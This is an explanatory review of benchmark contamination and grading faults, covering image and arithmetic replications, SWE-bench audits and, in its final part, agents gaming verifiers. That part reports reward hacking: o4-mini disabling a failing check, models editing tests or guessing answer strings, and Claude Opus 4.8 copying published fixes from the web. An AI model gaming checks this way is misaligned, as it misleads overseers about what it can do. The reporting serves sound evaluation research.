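CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships. Researchers had tuned models on its test images for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the test (*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, 2018). They drew about 2,000 new images from the same source collection and matched the original mix of search keywords within each class. Matching mattered because the mix could be unexpected; the most common keyword for aeroplanes was "stealth bomber". One researcher selected images by the original instructions, a second reviewed them, and nobody ran a model on the images until the set was complete. All 30 models lost accuracy on the new test, typically between 4 and 10 points.

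The 2019 study covered more CIFAR-10 models and found accuracy drops of 3 to 15 points. It also rebuilt the ImageNet test with 10,000 new photographs, and models lost 11 to 14 points on the new version. The table shows some of the results, with the shift in Φ⁻¹(accuracy) in the last column.

| Test | Model | Old test (%) | New test (%) | Drop (points) | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 0.45 |
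| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 0.31 |

The rankings hardly changed. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to 1.69 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 (95% interval 1.63 to 1.76) and 1.11 for ImageNet (1.07 to 1.19). The better models therefore led by more on the new tests, whereas strong adaptive overfitting would have reduced their lead.

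A slope above 1 is not conclusive, because harder items alone can produce one. The shift is a stricter check. On CIFAR-10 it is about the same for weak and strong models. On ImageNet it is slightly larger for the later models, as expected if they were overfit, but the difference lowers PNASNet's accuracy by only about 1.5 points and could also come from a different spread of difficulty in the new images.

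Recht and colleagues then showed that a test can easily become harder by accident. For each photograph, they asked at least ten paid workers whether it showed a given class, and they used the answers to assemble three versions of the new ImageNet test, all containing only correctly labelled images.

| How they chose the images | Average share of workers who selected an image | Average change from the old test (points) |
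|---|---|---|
| To match the old test's shares | 73% | −11.8 |
| At random from images that at least 70% selected | 85% | −3.2 |
| The most often selected images in each class | 93% | +2.1 |

The choice of version changed average accuracy by 14 points, more than the entire drop in question, so a small difference from the original curators' habits could account for the drop. Re-tuning the models' settings recovered only about 0.6 points on CIFAR-10.

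This design could still have missed overfitting if tuning had inflated every model's score by a similar amount. The ranking would have stayed the same, and the drop in scores would have looked like the effect of harder items. Recht and colleagues wrote that ruling this out would require old and new items from a single random split.

### Competitions with a hidden half

Kaggle competitions routinely split the test set into a public and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for the whole set but see only their public score until the competition ends. The private part is usually a random sample of the same data, so its items are no harder on average, and a systematic drop from public to private scores would have to come from adaptation to the public part.

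*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the scores agreed closely in all but one, even though the busiest had 35,247 submissions. Average differences were mostly within 2 points in either direction.

The best submissions had the most opportunity to overfit, so the study examined the top 10% separately in the four largest accuracy competitions. Public scores were about 1 point too high in one competition and too low by a similar amount in another. A finer statistical test found traces of adaptation, as the errors in public scores were more consistent with chance for each team's first submission than for the top submissions. But these test sets were so large that even a tiny error would be detectable.

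Five competitions had larger average differences. One did not split its data randomly, and the other four had very little independent test data. For example, one public set contained 90 examples, and another competition's 4,000 examples came from only seven people. The study suggests 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting. Few language-model benchmarks and hardly any agent benchmarks are that large.

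### Fresh arithmetic problems

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, applied the design to language models. They paid people, who were not allowed to use language models, to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 word problems modelled on GSM8K. A second person solved each problem, and the team discarded it if the answers differed. The team also matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K.

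The new problems don't seem to have been harder than the old ones, unlike the new photographs. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones. Many models still did worse on the new set. The last column shows the drop under a second prompt, with different worked examples and a different answer format.

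| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM1k (%) | Drop (points) | Drop, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd (based on Mistral 7B) | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0 | 75.5 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 75.0 | 0.9 | −1.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
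| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems in almost every size and version, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern to a lesser extent. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. For a mid-range model, a gap has to reach nearly 4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the pattern across a family is better evidence than most single results. Some single results also depend on the prompt. Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop shrank by more than half under the second prompt, while Gemini 1.5 Pro showed a drop only under the second prompt.

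Zhang and colleagues tested whether memorisation was responsible by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was weak, at 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but assigned the text a comparatively low probability. The Llemma models showed almost no drop, although their developers had disclosed that the training data included a few GSM8K test problems. Zhang and colleagues concluded that contamination was probably not the whole explanation. They suggested that developers had also trained on problems much like GSM8K's, or had picked the version of a model that did best on the test.

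A strong model may show no drop on a new test even if it saw the original in training, because if it can solve nearly all problems of this kind anyway, memorised answers add little to its score. Zhang and colleagues leaned towards this explanation because Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a drop, and it seemed unlikely that Mistral had cleaned the training data for that model alone.

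### Models that recite the test

GSM1k covered models up to mid-2024. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), Qin, Xie and colleagues looked for contamination more directly in four recent base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out the next questions in the test, with the correct answers. Qin and colleagues counted an item only if the model reproduced the full question, any answer options and the reference answer, none of which was in the prompt.

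| Base model | HumanEval recited (%) | GSM8K recited (%) | OpenBookQA recited (%) | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Average with recited items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3 | 80.1 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8 | 4.4 | 0 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7 | 5.1 | 0 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 78.0 | 76.5 |

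This is hard to explain unless the test items were in the training data. ERNIE reproduced a HumanEval problem with its original misspelling, "examble". When recited items were marked wrong, ERNIE fell from first place to last.

The adjusted score is a lower bound on ability, however, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. ERNIE solved 91.2% of GSM8K, and 17.2 points of that came from the one-fifth of problems it had not recited. It therefore solved about 86% of the unrecited problems, compared with 92% of the recited ones. If the unrecited problems were equally hard and absent from the training data, memorisation raised the score by only about 5 points, not the 74 that the adjustment removes. But ERNIE may have seen those problems in training too, even though it did not recite them. Testing it on new problems like those in GSM1k would show how much memorisation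 raised its score.

Contamination can give even a weak model high benchmark scores. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, obtained strong leaderboard scores after being trained on public test sets, but did not generalise meaningfully.

### Tasks from before and after the cutoff

Writing a faithful copy of a test takes a lot of work. A time-split test instead compares a model's results on tasks published before and after its training data ends. Scores may also drop because the newer tasks are harder, so the method needs models with different cutoffs. Suppose one model's data ends in January and another's in July. If both do worse on tasks from February onwards, the tasks probably became harder. If the second model's scores stay steady until July and then fall, contamination is more likely.

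LiveCodeBench collects single-answer programming problems from contest websites and records their dates, so that models can be tested on new ones. The 2024 paper that introduced it reported that one DeepSeek coding model did much worse on problems published after about September 2023, which suggested that the model had seen some of the older ones.

For agents, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, automated the collection of tasks like those in SWE-bench:

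1. They gathered about 450,000 proposed code changes from more than 30,000 Python projects, and kept the roughly 153,000 that resolved a reported issue, came with tests and met a few other conditions.
2. A language model read each project's files and wrote instructions for installing it. This worked for at least one task in 31% of the projects.
3. They ran each task's tests before and after the programmers' fix, and kept the task only if the results confirmed the fix, as in SWE-bench.
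4. A second model, trained on the human annotations from SWE-bench Verified, estimated how clear each issue was, how hard the task was and whether its tests were fair.

Badertdinov and colleagues assembled 21,336 tasks and chose 294 of them, from 169 projects, as a benchmark. They run every model themselves in the same simple scaffold with the same prompts, so a developer's own scaffold cannot affect the comparison. They concluded that contamination might have inflated some models' scores on SWE-bench Verified.

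That conclusion needs caution, because differences other than contamination can also contribute to a gap between the two benchmarks. People checked the Verified tasks, which come from just 12 projects, while a model judged whether SWE-rebench's tests were fair. That judge model agreed with human annotators in 67% of cases, compared with the 56% it would have achieved by always giving the more common answer. Unfair tests would lower every model's score, so a gap that is much larger for some models than for others of similar strength would be better evidence of contamination.

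Jimenez and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both compared old and new tasks on SWE-bench itself, but their comparisons were too weak to settle the question. Fresh tasks also lose their value with time. Badertdinov and colleagues published theirs partly so that others could train agents on them, so the benchmark needs a constant supply of new ones. If only 50 tasks are newer than a model's training cutoff, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 7 percentage points.

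### Familiar agent tasks with a twist

Another approach is to alter tasks that agents may have seen. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE and updates the tests to match. One change requires lowercase filenames. DeepSWE was already relatively free of contamination because, according to Epoch AI, its makers wrote its 113 tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects.

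When Qin and colleagues tested models on both versions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. They read this as a sign of overfitting to the familiar tasks. But the two models fell by similar amounts and kept their order, so by the reasoning Recht and colleagues applied to photographs, the new tasks could equally be harder. Qin and colleagues reported no results on the two versions from humans or from models too old to have been tuned on the originals.

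Qin and colleagues found more specific evidence on Terminal-Bench 4.0 by repeating an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker. An automatic judge checked whether agents mentioned rules that appear only in a task's hidden tests. While solving the tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro mentioned such rules on 9 of 63, and its predecessor Kimi-K3 on one. When Qin and colleagues prompted the models to list their instructions, Kimi-K3.1-Pro mentioned such rules on 34 of 66 tasks and Kimi-K3 on 6.

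One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and gives no vocal ranges, yet Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. Typical ranges are standard knowledge in music, so a single match could be an informed guess. The jump from one version of the model to the next is harder to explain as guessing. In the original audit, Kimi K3.1 also kept applying such a rule after Schaeffer and Räuker had edited the task to contradict it, which suggests it was following something learned in training. This evidence doesn't show how many points the model gained.

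### Why the photographs were more reassuring

ImageNet models lost 11 to 14 points on new photographs, while no language model lost more than about 8 on new arithmetic problems. The vision results are still reassuring, because models of similar strength lost similar amounts. On GSM1k, Llama 3 8B Instruct lost 6.2 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 0.9, although their GSM8K scores were less than a point apart. Harder problems cannot easily explain why one model lost so much more than the other.

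Web-scale training data is the best-supported explanation for why this happens with language models. Their developers collect text from across the internet, where copies of public tests circulate. Most of the vision models, by contrast, learned from a fixed training set that excluded the test images, so the test could influence them only through their developers' choices. The recitations show that test items reach language models' training data, and the large differences between the four base models suggest that careful developers can keep most of them out. The evidence that contamination occurs is much stronger than the evidence about how it affects scores. In the GSM1k data, the effect was modest.

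Tuning for named benchmarks probably also contributes, but the evidence is indirect. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and Math-Shepherd's score dropped sharply without clear signs of memorisation. Picking the best of 100 versions of a model would raise a score of around 80% on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems by less than 3 points, so it cannot explain a 7-point drop. Training on similar problems should not cause a large drop either, because it should help almost as much on a closely matched new test. Developers could have caused a large drop by repeatedly adjusting training in response to test results, but no study has documented this.

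Small tests can't explain why whole families of models erred in the same direction, since chance would raise some scores and lower others. They do make overfitting easier, as the Kaggle outliers suggest, and harder to detect. This matters most for agents. On CORE-Bench, the leading agents' high scores carried over to new subjects, but that check had only 19 tasks. Even with separate old and new sets of 300 tasks each, an agent scoring around 60% would have to drop about 8 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. That is as large as the worst drop on GSM1k.

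## What audits of agent benchmarks found in the tests

Running models on old and new benchmarks shows whether their scores carry over, but only if the verifier grades both correctly. Several groups have checked the grading by reviewing tasks, tests and solutions one at a time.

### Why agents' work is hard to grade

A program grades a multiple-choice question by comparing one letter with an answer key, and the main thing that can go wrong is an error in the key. An agent produces something more complicated, such as a repaired program or a changed flight booking, and many different results may be correct. The verifier has to accept all of them and reject everything else, usually by checking only a few properties. The agent also depends on tools, files and websites, any of which can break.

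In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Zhu, Jin and colleagues set out two conditions for a sound agent benchmark. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task exactly when it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the verifier reports a pass exactly when the agent has completed the task. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns these conditions into specific checks, such as whether a reference solution passes and whether the tests cover unusual inputs. A third part of the checklist covers what the benchmark's makers report about its limits.

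Of the ten popular benchmarks Zhu and colleagues audited, seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. They then measured how much some of the faults changed scores. The table also includes CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark they repaired with the checklist.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Some requests are impossible by design, and an agent that does nothing passes them | A do-nothing agent scores 38% |
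| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | Correctness overstated by about 31 points |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | Text matching ignores irrelevant extra text, and an AI judge accepts empty answers | Scores overstated by 1.4 to 5.2 points |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | 13 of 46 tasks broke when real websites changed | One agent's score understated by 28 points |
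| CVE-Bench | The verifier looks for an attack command in a log without checking that it ran | Scores overstated by 32.5 points |

On τ-bench, the do-nothing agent beat a GPT-4o agent that scored 35%. The OSWorld fault is directly relevant to whether agent benchmarks wear out faster, because those tasks, unlike a fixed list of questions, got worse with age even though nobody had tuned or trained on them.

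The ten benchmarks were popular and open-source, so they may not represent agent benchmarks in general. The checklist gives every item one point, regardless of how many verdicts the fault would change. It is still useful for finding omissions. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies it to a new benchmark for AI research agents and identifies the lack of a human baseline as the main gap.

### How developers chose the 500 tasks

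Zhu and colleagues recommend that people check the tests by hand, and cite SWE-bench Verified on this point. For that benchmark, OpenAI recruited 93 developers with Python experience, who had to pass a trial based on 50 tasks that its engineers had already labelled. They then screened 1,699 of the original 2,294 tasks:

1. Three developers separately rated how unclear the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions, each on a scale from 0 to 3.
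2. OpenAI kept the most severe of the three ratings. It removed the task if either rating was 2 or more, or if a developer had reported another major fault.
3. From the remaining tasks, OpenAI took as many as possible with an estimated solution time of over an hour, then filled the other places at random.

The developers flagged unfair tests in 61.1% of the tasks and unclear issues in 38.3%. One test in the original set required a warning in the exact words that the project's programmers had chosen in a discussion the agent could not see. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, which OpenAI thought was probably too many, since a single objection was enough to remove a task. Many faulty tasks still got through.

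### The audit of 138 difficult tasks

In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in 82 tasks (59.4%), which made those tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable person or model. This rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had selected tasks that o3 often failed.

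In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required one particular way of writing the solution. In one task, a user of pylint, a tool that checks Python code, asks for its diagrams to show type hints. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the request never mentions, so an agent that adds the type hints correctly still fails if it gives its function a different name.

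In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue didn't request. One issue is that SymPy's nthroot_mod function, which solves equations in modular arithmetic, misses a solution of zero. The programmers had fixed this bug together with two others, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the bug in the issue but failed the tests for the other two. The last seven tasks had other faults.

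OpenAI also checked for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, while a judge model rated how much their answers revealed. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes. GPT-5.2 gave the exact fix for one task after seeing a fragment of the issue, Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini reproduced an issue and its fix when given only the task's ID.

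These examples are strong evidence that the models were trained on some of the material. They don't show how much this raised the models' scores, and OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model recalled.

### Scores above the supposed ceiling

If no system could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score on SWE-bench Verified would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, so systems would have had less than 3 points left to gain instead of the apparent 19, and the benchmark would have been saturated rather than stagnant.

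A model can score above 83.6% only by passing some of the faulty tasks. A model that has memorized the programmers' fix can pass them by reproducing details such as the required function name, get_annotation. A score above 83.6% can therefore be a sign of contamination.

Later scores went well above it. If nobody had changed the faulty tasks' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 must have passed at least 20 of those tasks to reach its reported 87.6%, and Claude Opus 5 at least 67 to reach its 97.0%. Opus 5 must have passed at least 34 of the 49 tasks with narrow tests, even if it passed all 33 of the other faulty tasks.

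The 83.6% figure is therefore not a hard limit, and agents may pass tasks that require unstated details for reasons other than contamination. An agent could fix related bugs in nthroot_mod without being asked, or guess a function's name from the style of the surrounding code. Some of the engineers' judgements may also have been too harsh. But lucky guesses seem unlikely to explain all 34 passes on such tasks.

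Contamination can also be hard to see in the total score. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 tasks, including 31 faulty ones that it passes only from memory. Its score of 80% is below the ceiling, so it wouldn't raise suspicion, but without those 31 passes it would be 73.8%. Results on the faulty tasks alone would be better evidence of contamination.

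One of the 31 tasks, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called edit_only that the issue doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. A model could learn this from Django's public release notes without seeing the benchmark, but it would still have an advantage that has little to do with its ability to fix bugs.

Before OpenAI's audit, Epoch AI had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks (25 to 50) were faulty, partly because the projects' maintainers had accepted every official fix. Their acceptance shows that the official fixes were good enough for the projects, but not that other correct fixes would pass the tests. As of September 2026, Epoch AI's SWE-bench page labels the benchmark "Flawed", though it still gives the old estimate. The label is part of a new series of benchmark audits, which Stewart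 (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* the following month.

### What an audit of failures misses

OpenAI's sample consisted of tasks that o3 often failed, so it was well suited to finding tests that reject correct work. It was less suited to finding tests that accept wrong work, because o3 would pass those tasks and they would be left out of the sample. Many of the 362 tasks outside the audit could therefore have weak tests.

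Yu and colleagues wrote stricter tests, which rejected 19.8% of the leading agents' solutions that had passed the original tests. An earlier study, which Zhu and colleagues cite, found that wrong solutions had passed on 5.2% of the tasks, enough to make 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect.

Correcting only one kind of error can make a score less accurate. Suppose a model passes 400 of the 418 sound tasks and none of the 82 faulty ones, for a score of 80%. Removing the faulty tasks raises its score to 95.7%. But if a fifth of its passes were undeserved, it solved only 320 of the 418, or 76.6%. The original 80% was closer to that figure than the partly corrected score because the two errors had nearly cancelled out.

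Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail, including any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The calculation above suggests that the second score would be misleading if the cleaning covered only tasks that models had failed.

Asking the software's maintainers is another way to look for false passes. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed solutions that the automatic grader had passed. Their projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. They would have rejected many of the solutions. But maintainers may reject code that fixes the bug but is hard to read or doesn't fit the project, so the rejections aren't a direct count of false passes.

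### Grading errors in SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. A day later, the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, with analysis by Claude, that found weak tests were common. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, requires a way to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. In another, the project's programmers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave the same as "is one of". The tests require this incorrect behavior, so a correct solution fails.

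OpenAI later audited the 731 public tasks itself. An automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, running the code where necessary, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task.

The review with AI agents classed 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken, and the engineers classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. In one broken task, the instructions show a table of contents entry with one space at the start, but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly will fail. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

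The two reviews disagreed most about weak tests, which were the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agent review. Both figures could be too low, because the reviewers saw only flagged tasks. The forum post's random sample avoided that problem but depended on one person's standards and a model's analysis. A commenter who had audited the whole set put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

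The number of sound tasks is not a firm ceiling on scores here either, because models can pass some tasks that the audits call broken. The best model's score of 80.3% amounts to about 587 passes, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests are weak. Setting aside the 69 or so whose main fault was a weak test leaves 180 broken tasks, and the model must still have passed at least 36 of them. Memorization may not explain those passes, since OpenAI had found less contamination in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix.

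Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, measured both kinds of grading error on the same attempts. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company ran ten model configurations three times on each of 30 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 30 from DeepSWE, then had a language model judge the solutions. SWE-Bench Pro's verifier accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones. For DeepSWE, the rates were 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve has an interest in this result, and the judge can make mistakes.

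Errors of this size would also bring models' scores closer together. If a verifier accepts a share *a* of wrong solutions and rejects a share *r* of correct ones, a model that really solves a share *p* of the tasks gets an expected score of

*s* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *r*)*p*.

With Datacurve's rates for SWE-Bench Pro, *s* is 0.085 + 0.675*p*. A real lead of 10 points becomes 6.75 points, and a perfect model scores 76%. With the rates for DeepSWE, the 10-point lead shrinks only to about 9.9. The formula assumes the verifier is wrong equally often for every model. A model that remembers the official fixes would avoid the false rejections and gain an extra advantage over one that doesn't.

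### Tasks that no agent has passed

A benchmark needs unsolved tasks to measure future progress, but a task may be unsolved only because it is faulty. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, investigated this using records from building Terminal-Bench 3. The records cover 639 tasks and 28,801 runs, including runs of each task author's own solution, runs that submitted nothing, and runs in which agents were told to pass by any means.

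There were 125 tasks that no agent had passed honestly. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues gave each one the first label in the table that applied.

| Evidence | Label | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The author's own solution fails | Broken reference solution | 14 |
| Technical breakdowns caused at least half of the agents' failures | Infrastructure-limited | 8 |
| A saved result shows that an agent could defeat the verifier | Passable only by an exploit | 4 |
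| The author's solution passed every recorded run | Certified-unsolved candidate | 78 |
| None of the above | Solvability not certified | 21 |

Only 78 of the 125 tasks (62%) were credible evidence of something agents can't yet do. Agents failed one of these tasks in all 33 attempts, with a typical attempt producing about 275,000 tokens of output. Another task, which was not credible evidence, also appears as 0% on a leaderboard, but all 18 attempts at it ended in a technical failure before the agent had done any substantial work.

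Of the other 47 tasks, 21 merely lack evidence and are not necessarily faulty. The evidence for the 78 certified tasks is also limited, because 53 were certified on a single run of the author's solution. More fundamentally, an author's solution passes a narrow test almost by definition. The pylint task could pass this screen because the programmers' fix uses the name get_annotation, even though the test rejects other correct solutions. Some of the 78 tasks may have the same fault. To find out, organisers would need correct solutions from people who had not seen the author's.

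Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also examined 555 proposed tasks that the benchmark's reviewers had rejected. A language model assigned each rejection a main reason based on the review discussion.

| Main reason for rejection | Average honest pass rate |
|---|---|
| Too easy | 64% |
| Verifier open to exploits | 41% |
| Broken or unpredictable setup | 18% |
| Unclear instructions | 17% |
| Verifier too narrow, or task too hard | 10% |

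Agents did almost as badly on broken and unclear tasks as on those with narrow verifiers or excessive difficulty, so an organiser who selects tasks because agents fail them will collect faulty tasks along with difficult ones. Faulty tasks also tend to make up more of the unsolved tasks as models improve, because models solve the sound ones first. In SWE-bench Verified, the 82 known faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark but 59% of the tasks that o3 struggled with. Scores near the top then depend increasingly on how models handle faulty tests, even if nobody has tuned a system to the benchmark.

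## What agents do when the answer or the grader is within reach

A model taking a multiple-choice exam can affect its score only through its answers, but an agent can also run programs, read files and often use the web. The agent needs these tools to do the task, but they may also let it find a published solution or interfere with the verifier. Such loopholes don't affect scores until agents are capable enough to find them. A benchmark that ranked one generation of agents correctly can therefore inflate the scores of the next, even though its tasks and tests haven't changed.

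### How a stronger agent can invalidate a sound test

Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), divide cheating on evaluations into "solution contamination", which happens through runtime leakage, and "grader gaming", a form of reward hacking.

A leaked answer may be in a project's later history, in a file left in the test environment, or on a website that hosts the benchmark. In one of CAISI's examples of grader gaming, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made a check in the code fail. It disabled the check instead, and its solution passed.

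NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair by penalising models that follow the intent of the instructions.

Shortcuts can distort measured progress. Suppose an agent can solve a share *p* of the tasks and passes a share *q* of the rest by a shortcut. Its expected score is *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*. An older agent that can solve 60% of the tasks and never finds a shortcut scores 60%. If its successor can solve 65% and finds a shortcut on 40% of the rest, it scores 79%, which is 19 points higher even though it can solve only 5 points more of the tasks.

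Cheating was still a minor problem in CAISI's own tests in late 2025. Its staff used a language model to search old logs for successes achieved by cheating, then checked each flagged case by hand. They found such successes in 0.3% of logs on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, about the same share on SWE-bench Verified, and 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench. These are lower bounds, because the search may have missed some cases.

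Most of these attempts failed. All 14 models in the Cybench logs tried at least once to guess the secret string that proves a task is solved, and none guessed right. Several models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the harness restores the tests before grading. Only o3 and GPT-5, two of the newest and most capable models in the logs, solved Cybench tasks by finding solutions online.

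### The same benchmark with the answers closed off

The most direct evidence that this has changed comes from Cursor, a company that makes coding agents. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026) describes an audit of 731 SWE-Bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting ("Opus 4.8 Max"). A second AI agent read each run without knowing whether it had passed. It found that in 57% of the runs, Opus had located the accepted fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In another 9%, Opus had taken the fix from the project history that came with the task. Opus had retrieved the answer in 63% of the runs that passed.

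Cursor then reran the benchmark in a stricter harness that removed the project history before the agent started and blocked all web access except to sites for installing software packages. Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

If the stricter score fairly measures what an agent can do unaided, Opus 4.8 Max used a known fix to pass about half of the tasks it could not solve itself (14.1 of 27.0 points), and Composer 2.5 did so on 45% (20.7 of 46.0 points). Composer's score therefore dropped more because it had more unsolved tasks on which a fix could help, not because it was better at finding fixes.

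The 63% also overstates how much the score was inflated, because Opus often looked up fixes it did not need. Retrieved fixes account for about 55 of its 87.1 points. If it kept all its other passes in the stricter harness, it must have solved about three quarters of the tasks whose fixes it had previously looked up.

Cursor also tested more models on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has similar tasks in several programming languages:

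| Model and effort setting | Open access (%) | Restricted access (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2 | 82.0 | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8 | 80.5 | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0 | 75.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8 | 74.4 | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3 | 76.1 | 0.3 |

Restricting access cut Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 from 14.8 points to 6.0, so more than half of the apparent progress between them came from access to known fixes. It also moved Composer 2.5 from ninth to last among the 18 combinations of model and effort setting.

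Part of the drop could come from losing legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation. But Opus 4.6 lost almost nothing, which suggests that honest browsing contributed little to scores on these tasks. The size of the drop also depended on the prompt. Agents tried to cheat more often when Cursor told them to work without stopping. Cursor's copies of the tasks also predated a SWE-bench update that removed later project history, so cheating through that history may matter less now.

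Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It competes with other makers of coding agents, and Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as the company's own CursorBench. However, the study also reports a result unfavorable to Cursor's own model, which had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro.

### Unearned passes in 3,810 runs

Cursor's experiment measured the effect on scores. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined how agents had obtained their passes. They work at Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, and audited 3,810 passing runs on five agent benchmarks. They call a pass "unearned" if the verifier accepted a run that did not really complete the intended task. The audit had three steps:

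1. A program scanned each run for warning signs, such as use of the project history, outside websites or grading files.
2. A language model read the run and labelled the pass as legitimate, unearned, or a confirmed violation. A violation required evidence of a concrete way around the task, a deliberate choice to use it, and a link to the grade.
3. A second model challenged the label. If the two models disagreed, another model decided.

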